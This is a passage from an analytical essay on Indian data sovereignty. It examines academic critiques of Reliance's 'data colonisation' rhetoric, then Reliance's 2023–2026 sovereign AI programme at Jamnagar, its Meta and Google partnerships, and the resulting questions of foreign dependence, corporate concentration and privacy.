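If every company that profits from records is a coloniser, as this definition implies, the word no longer distinguishes a company that Indian courts, voters and tax inspectors can reach from one that they mostly can't. The definition also accounts for little of what people gain. Dutta and Mazumdar report the view of the scholars Amrute and Murillo that "data colonialism" does not capture the many roles technology plays in poorer countries. For example, a theory in which the company only takes doesn't easily account for people who first got online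 through Jio.

Accountability is Ambani's best argument here, but it depends on whether Indian authorities are willing to act. Mishra relays complaints from other telecom companies that TRAI let Jio "test" its network on a scale far beyond the norm. After Jio had become the largest data provider, the regulator also stopped counting a company's share of data when defining significant market power. Competitors had an obvious motive to complain, but if they were even partly right, being close to the regulator helped Jio escape control.

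Mishra uses the concept to criticise the Indian government as well as Ambani. He concludes from policy documents and speeches that the government, in its version of decolonisation, disputes only who extracts the data. He borrows an idea from the political psychologist Ashis Nandy, who wrote that colonised people are tempted to fight their rulers "within the psychological limits set by the latter". Here the limit is the belief that data is an asset for somebody to exploit.

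One of his examples shows how useful the language of colonialism can be in an ordinary commercial dispute. When the retailer Future Group agreed to sell assets to Reliance, Amazon objected that a 2019 agreement gave it special rights over those assets. Future replied by calling Amazon "the East India Company of the 21st century". Amazon's nationality mattered little to what the contract allowed, which a court would have to decide, but the comparison could encourage the public to side with the Indian buyer.

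The natural response to Mishra is that it matters a great deal who does the extracting. The 2019 draft e-commerce policy argued that foreign companies had a "first mover advantage" which left Indian ones little chance to create valuable digital products. This can happen when data improves a service, the better service attracts more users, and those users supply more data. A newcomer may never catch up without help, even if its engineers are as good. Indian ownership could also keep more of the profits, skilled work and technical knowledge in the country, which would be a real benefit even if users receive no payment.

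Mishra questions whether companies with the same business model would serve the public any better. His case is stronger against Reliance than against Indian companies in general. The first-mover argument supports helping a start-up with no data and little capital, but Reliance had a turnover of $90.1 billion in the year to March 2019, and a year later it had 388 million telecom subscribers and Facebook as a partner. A policy that protected newcomers from established platforms would therefore have to protect some of them from Reliance.

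### Whose sovereignty

Kovacs and Ranganathan base their discussion of sovereignty on the principle in the *Puttaswamy* judgment that it belongs to the people, who entrust part of it to the state. Localisation strengthens the state and perhaps some domestic companies, but it takes away a person's choice about where to keep her data. It may also leave her with fewer services, since some foreign companies will not move their servers. They conclude that for citizens localisation seems to mean "a transfer of power to domestic elites". For example, under Jio's position on decryption keys, an Indian whose messages moved from a foreign server to a domestic one could lose protection against her own government.

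Kovacs and Ranganathan also reject the idea of ownership that Ambani's comparison with a bank depends on. Much of the value of data comes from combining many people's records, and a company can infer things about a person from data about others. A bank no longer has the money a depositor withdraws, but a company may be able to predict a person's behaviour almost as well after she withdraws her records from a large data set. Kovacs and Ranganathan would treat data as an extension of the body, which the law protects in ways that go beyond property. For example, nobody may sell herself into slavery, even if she wants to. They cite reports that people lost access to food rations when their fingerprints failed to match their records in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and that some died as a result.

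The bodily comparison is more useful for explaining those harms than for deciding what should happen to a shopping history. A citizen alone has almost no power to bargain with Google or Meta, so she needs a state that can do it for her. The Srikrishna committee made a version of this argument when it said that local storage would make companies' legal obligations easier to enforce. Kovacs and Ranganathan accept that a stronger position for India among nations is "not an undesirable goal in itself", but they object that the state has kept the power it claims on the people's behalf. If they are right, people need rights they can use against the state as well as against companies, and a state can grant those without requiring local storage.

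Dutta and Mazumdar asked activists and scholars what data sovereignty would mean if it did not belong to the state. They held four online roundtables with ten participants over four months, turned the conversations into a podcast series, attended two workshops run by digital-rights groups in Delhi, and used press reports. The researchers say they shared the participants' aim of building an alternative idea of sovereignty. Muslim activists and legal scholars whom they invited declined because the subject was too sensitive. The study can therefore show how a group of committed critics thinks, but not how common their views are.

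The participants cared less about who owned data than about knowing how it was used and limiting that use. One said the state should use a photograph taken for a driving licence for that purpose and not for a criminal investigation. Another complained that under the 2023 Act the state can digitise what people give it when they apply for a licence or certificate, then assume their consent forever. The participants did not want to hand control to communities, because caste and religious hierarchies would decide who spoke for the community. They preferred public accountability, citing groups that use published government data to check whether welfare programmes are working. Dutta and Mazumdar conclude that the Indian state itself practises a form of data colonialism.

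Supporters of Indian industry could fairly object that this approach does little about the profits of foreign platforms. A rule limiting what the police may do with a photograph doesn't affect Google's advertising business. But this approach does address harms that Ambani's version leaves out. In 2020 sanitation workers in Chandigarh went on strike against GPS watches that the city made them wear. According to Dutta and Mazumdar, they objected to the inconvenience of being tracked more than to a loss of privacy, and the head of their movement called the system "modern day slavery". Their dispute was with an Indian city government, and they would have had the same complaint wherever it stored the data.

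## Reliance's sovereign AI programme, 2023 to 2026

### From owning data to owning AI

When Akash Ambani asked in 2024 for incentives to build data centres in India, Reliance was already planning a very large one. In September 2023 it had announced a partnership with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to run AI models. The two companies planned to build computing infrastructure in India and develop a language model trained on the country's languages. In October 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Mukesh Ambani on stage in Mumbai and agreed to supply Nvidia's newest chips for a data centre at Jamnagar, in Gujarat. Huang told the audience that India should not export data to import intelligence.

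In 2018 Ambani complained that foreign companies took Indians' data and kept the earnings. Huang saw the loss as coming one step later, when India buys back the AI that foreigners have made from the data. A government can try to keep data at home by passing a storage law, but to make its own AI a country needs data centres, engineers and a great many chips, which Huang's company, Nvidia, sells.

Ambani adopted the language of technology and manufacturing in his annual addresses. Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2024) was about becoming a "deep-tech" company for "Viksit Bharat", the government's phrase for a developed India, and he used much the same theme a year later. At the August 2025 AGM he launched Reliance Intelligence, an AI subsidiary that was to have Google and Meta as partners. Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025) printed the speech.

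In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Ambani argued that India could not afford to rent intelligence. He pledged that Reliance and Jio would invest ₹10 lakh crore (₹10 trillion, or about $110 billion) over seven years, which is roughly ₹143,000 crore a year. According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026), the group's entire capital spending in the year to March 2026, on refineries, shops and telecoms as well as AI, was ₹144,271 crore. Reliance would therefore have to roughly double its annual investment to keep the pledge, unless it counts projects it would have built anyway.

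Ambani stated the new position most fully at the AGM of 19 June 2026. He said India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere" and had to become "a creator, adopter, and global leader". He wanted "AI self-sufficiency" to be a national mission alongside energy self-sufficiency.

### What remains of the 2018 argument

National self-reliance has survived best from the 2018 argument, though Ambani now gives a different reason for it. He told shareholders that India had learned from wars, broken supply chains and swings in commodity prices to be "atma nirbhar", or self-reliant, in critical resources and technologies. This argument concerns security of supply and does not depend on foreign companies having exploited Indians. In 2018 he also wanted wealth brought back to India, whereas in 2026 he and his son Akash spoke of earning it abroad by exporting technology that Jio had developed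 at home.

In 2018 Mukesh Ambani said that an Indian's data did not belong to any corporation, Indian or global. Reliance has since almost stopped arguing that individuals own their data. When the Ambanis spoke of "data" at the 2026 meeting, they usually meant internet access again, as in the boast that Jio had made data affordable for every Indian. When Mukesh Ambani did mean records about people, he treated them as a company asset, saying that Reliance Retail's "deep understanding of Indian consumers and wealth of data" let it offer better products.

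Ambani still spoke of sharing gains, but the beneficiaries had changed. He called "shared growth" a sacred commitment when describing Reliance's relationship with its shareholders. Some of this is only courtesy, since an AGM is a meeting of shareholders. But in 2026 Reliance was about to sell shares in Jio, which gave it a natural occasion to offer something to the people whose records it holds.

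Jio Platforms listed on the stock market on 28 October after raising ₹30,213 crore, according to IANS's *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026). ANI's *Jio Platforms IPO* (2026) reported that the draft prospectus provided only for new shares, with no sale by existing owners, and reserved some for employees and Reliance's shareholders. Subscribers with savings could buy a share of Jio's profits like anyone else, but they received no shares for having supplied data. The Week found that in the June draft Jio planned to use ₹27,500 crore of a hoped-for ₹37,700 crore to repay its telecom subsidiary's debt, so the sale was not mainly a way to pay for AI.

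Reliance's commitment to customers' consent has lasted better than its commitment to their ownership of data. Jio promised that its new AI assistants would act only with the customer's permission, log every action and ask for confirmation before making a payment. These useful protections let customers refuse a service, but don't entitle them to any of the money Jio makes if they accept.

### The "sovereign AI backbone" at Jamnagar

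Akash Ambani, now managing director of Jio Platforms, told the 2026 AGM that the biggest obstacle to AI in India was "the scarcity and high cost of compute", the processing power that AI models need. He said Reliance Intelligence would address this by building "India's sovereign AI backbone" at Jamnagar, where Reliance has the world's largest oil refinery. It would run on solar power from the group's plants in Kutch, a district to the north. He said the first 120 megawatts would be in service by the end of 2026.

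Reliance was starting with a fleet of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Akash Ambani said the fleet was equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, and that the full 120 megawatts could support the equivalent of more than 200,000. The number of chips Reliance had actually bought must be considerably smaller, because each GB300 does the work of several H100s. The comparison applies only to inference, the running of a finished model, so it is a better guide to how many users Jamnagar could serve than to whether Reliance could train an advanced model there.

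By early December there was no public report that the first phase had opened, though Reliance still had a few weeks to meet its target. Ambani had promised in August 2025 that Jio would list in the first half of 2026, and that timetable had already slipped.

The backbone is meant to support two kinds of business. Companies and public bodies would be able to run AI models on Reliance's machines, which Akash Ambani called "sovereign hosting within India". He promised them "full model transparency and portability", so that every enterprise could "own its AI journey". If Reliance delivers portability, customers could move their models and data to another host, which would make them much harder to overcharge.

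The public would get a set of services designed to work in 22 Indian languages. JioBharatIQ is a general assistant, AI Vyapar is for small merchants, and three others cover health, education and farming. Akash Ambani contrasted them with foreign systems that "build in English and translate later". His criticism had some basis, because models trained mostly on English tend to break Indian scripts into many more fragments, which makes each answer slower and more expensive, and they know less about Indian life. But he gave no test results showing that Jio's services did better, and he didn't name their underlying models. The Nvidia partnership had set out in 2023 to produce an Indian language model, but when he described Reliance Intelligence's partnerships in 2026, he named Google's and Meta's models.

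### The Meta lease

Nine days before that meeting, Reliance had agreed to build a different data centre at Jamnagar for Meta. Reliance Industries said in *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026) that it would deliver 168 megawatts within two years, with an option for more. Reliance will design, build and manage the centre, and supply it with renewable power and network connections. Meta will lease the capacity, which is 40% more than that of the first phase of the sovereign backbone, which Akash Ambani ranked among the largest AI projects being built anywhere.

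Reliance said the centre would "serve Meta's global infrastructure, supporting its core business and AI compute needs". Meta (2026) put more emphasis on India, saying the centre would bring Meta's products and AI closer to one of its fastest-growing groups of users. Both descriptions can be true, because Meta can use the same machines for a WhatsApp user in Pune and for AI work unrelated to India. Neither company called the project sovereign or said whose data it would hold.

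Ambani could fairly present the lease as progress on his old complaint about wealth, because Meta will spend money in India that it might have spent elsewhere. It will pay rent to an Indian company and, by its own account, the full cost of the energy and water. But Meta will keep the profit from whatever it does in the building. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, attributes the deal to large technology companies' search for cheaper power and land. If that is right, India is selling electricity and space, and the deal has little to do with its people's data, which Ambani once described as the country's great natural resource.

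The lease also gives Reliance a large foreign tenant, so it has more reason than before to want foreign platforms to set up in India rather than be kept out.

### Free Gemini for Jio customers

The partnership with Google reaches far more people. In October 2025 the two companies began giving Jio customers on unlimited 5G plans 18 free months of Google AI Pro, a paid subscription to Google's Gemini models. They valued the offer at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. Akash Ambani said that by June 2026 it was available free to "hundreds of millions of Jio users", though the number who use it may be much lower.

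The offer gives students and shopkeepers a very capable product on generous terms. But the AI is created elsewhere and consumed in India, and Reliance was distributing it on a scale that none of its own AI services had yet reached. Jio attracted its first customers with free data in 2016 and charged them later. Google may hope to do the same when the earliest subscriptions run out in the spring of 2027. By then, people will have become used to Gemini and perhaps stored documents with it.

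Akash Ambani did not mention data when he described the offer to shareholders. When the offer began, Google's ordinary consumer terms let it use people's conversations with Gemini to improve its AI unless they turned that setting off, and human reviewers could read a sample. If those terms apply to Jio's customers, Indians are giving an American company their conversations in exchange for a free service, which is very close to what Mukesh Ambani called data colonisation in 2018. He could defend the offer on the grounds that customers choose it freely, but that was also true of Google's users in 2018.

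### Who controls each layer

An AI service depends on several layers, from the land under the data centre to the law that governs the data, and different parties can control different layers. The table compares the two projects at Jamnagar. "Control" here means the power to withhold something or change its terms.

| Layer | Reliance's backbone (120 MW first phase) | Meta's leased centre (168 MW) |
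|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Reliance, using its own solar plants | Reliance supplies them and Meta pays for the energy |
| Building | Reliance | Reliance builds and manages it, on the terms of Meta's lease |
| Chips | Reliance runs them; Nvidia controls new supply, subject to US export rules | Not announced, but presumably Meta's choice |
| Cloud software | Reliance runs the service; the suppliers of the software are mostly undisclosed | Presumably Meta |
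| Models | Meta's Llama for businesses; unnamed models for Jio's own services | Meta |
| User data | Reliance and its business customers, depending on their contracts | Meta |
| Governing law | Indian law | Indian law for the site, and American law for Meta as well |

Reliance is strongest in the physical layers, as one would expect of an energy and construction company. It also controls the daily operation of the backbone. An Indian business that rents computing there will deal with an Indian supplier under Indian law, and no foreign cloud company can close its account. This is useful, particularly for a bank or a hospital.

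Reliance is much weaker in chips and models, though some models leave it more dependent than others. Its joint venture with Meta, in which Reliance holds 70%, offers Indian companies services based on Llama. Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so Reliance can keep a copy and run it without Meta's help. Meta still sets the licence and decides whether to publish any later version. It has not published all of Llama's training data, so the "full model transparency" that Akash Ambani promised could not cover all of that data. Reliance has even less independence with Gemini, because Google keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the service.

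The United States could plausibly stop selling advanced chips and AI services to India. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. If a ban came, the chips already at Jamnagar and the copies of Llama would keep working, but Jio's customers would lose Gemini. Reliance could not expand the backbone with new Nvidia chips, and its existing ones would gradually wear out and become outdated.

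Reliance uses "sovereign" to mean that an Indian company owns and runs the infrastructure and that the data on it stays in India under Indian law. The backbone can meet that standard. But Ambani also speaks of "AI self-sufficiency", which would require India to manage without foreign suppliers, and Jamnagar is a long way from that. Reliance's oil refinery next door has been very profitable, but it has not made India energy independent, because India imports most of its crude oil.

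### Dependence, local servers and one large company

Reliance openly acknowledges its dependence on foreign technology. "No company, however large, can build the future alone," Akash Ambani told the AGM, and he proposed to combine the best global technologies with Indian infrastructure, knowledge and "India-first governance". This is a sensible, if incomplete, reply. No Indian company makes a chip that could replace Nvidia's, and waiting for one would leave Indian businesses without affordable computing for years. Experience in running large data centres may also be necessary for harder work later.

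The reply is more convincing when Reliance has a plan to replace what it rents. It described one for satellites at the same meeting. Jio would lease capacity from foreign operators for now, build its own ground stations, and study whether to launch a "sovereign" constellation. In AI, the Ambanis spoke of original Indian technology and of hiring researchers, but the plans they presented for Reliance Intelligence included no date for replacing an American model or chip with an Indian one.

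The Meta lease shows that a server's location does not settle who can obtain the data on it. Data that Meta keeps at Jamnagar will be within reach of both Indian and American courts. The CLOUD Act, which Nick Clegg had recommended to India as a route to foreign evidence, also obliges American providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it, when a valid US order requires it. Reliance's own hosting, also in Gujarat, offers better protection on this point because its customers' data need not pass into the control of an American company.

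Concentration is in one respect a more serious worry than dependence, because Reliance's further success would make it worse. At the 2026 AGM the group reported 524 million Jio users, 387 million registered retail customers and an average of 451 million monthly users on JioHotstar, its streaming service. These counts include many of the same people. The overlap is commercially useful because a company that can link the records learns what a household watches, buys and asks about. JioHotstar was already preparing to let viewers shop without leaving a programme.

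Reliance's planned assistants would go further into private life. Jio's network carries 20 billion minutes of phone calls a day, and the company planned to let any customer bring an AI agent into a call by saying "Hey Jio". The agent would transcribe up to ten speakers and send everyone a summary. Jio said the agent would join "always only with your consent", but did not explain whether everyone else on the call would have to agree. Its home system, Jio TeleFrame, would use agents that "know you – your family, your routines, the room around you". The risk here does not depend on foreign ownership, so an Indian who would be uneasy about Google listening in her kitchen has much the same reason to be uneasy about Jio.

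The best defence of Reliance's size is that it can lower prices. Computing is expensive to build but becomes cheaper per user at scale, and Jio did bring down the cost of mobile internet for hundreds of millions of people. Akash Ambani promised that Reliance Intelligence would do the same for AI by the end of the decade. Reliance will also compete with other Indian groups, such as Adani, and with the American cloud companies. How well that competition protects customers depends on how easily they can leave. A state government that had moved its health records and farm advice onto Reliance's infrastructure could credibly threaten to leave only if its contract guaranteed the portability that Akash Ambani promised.
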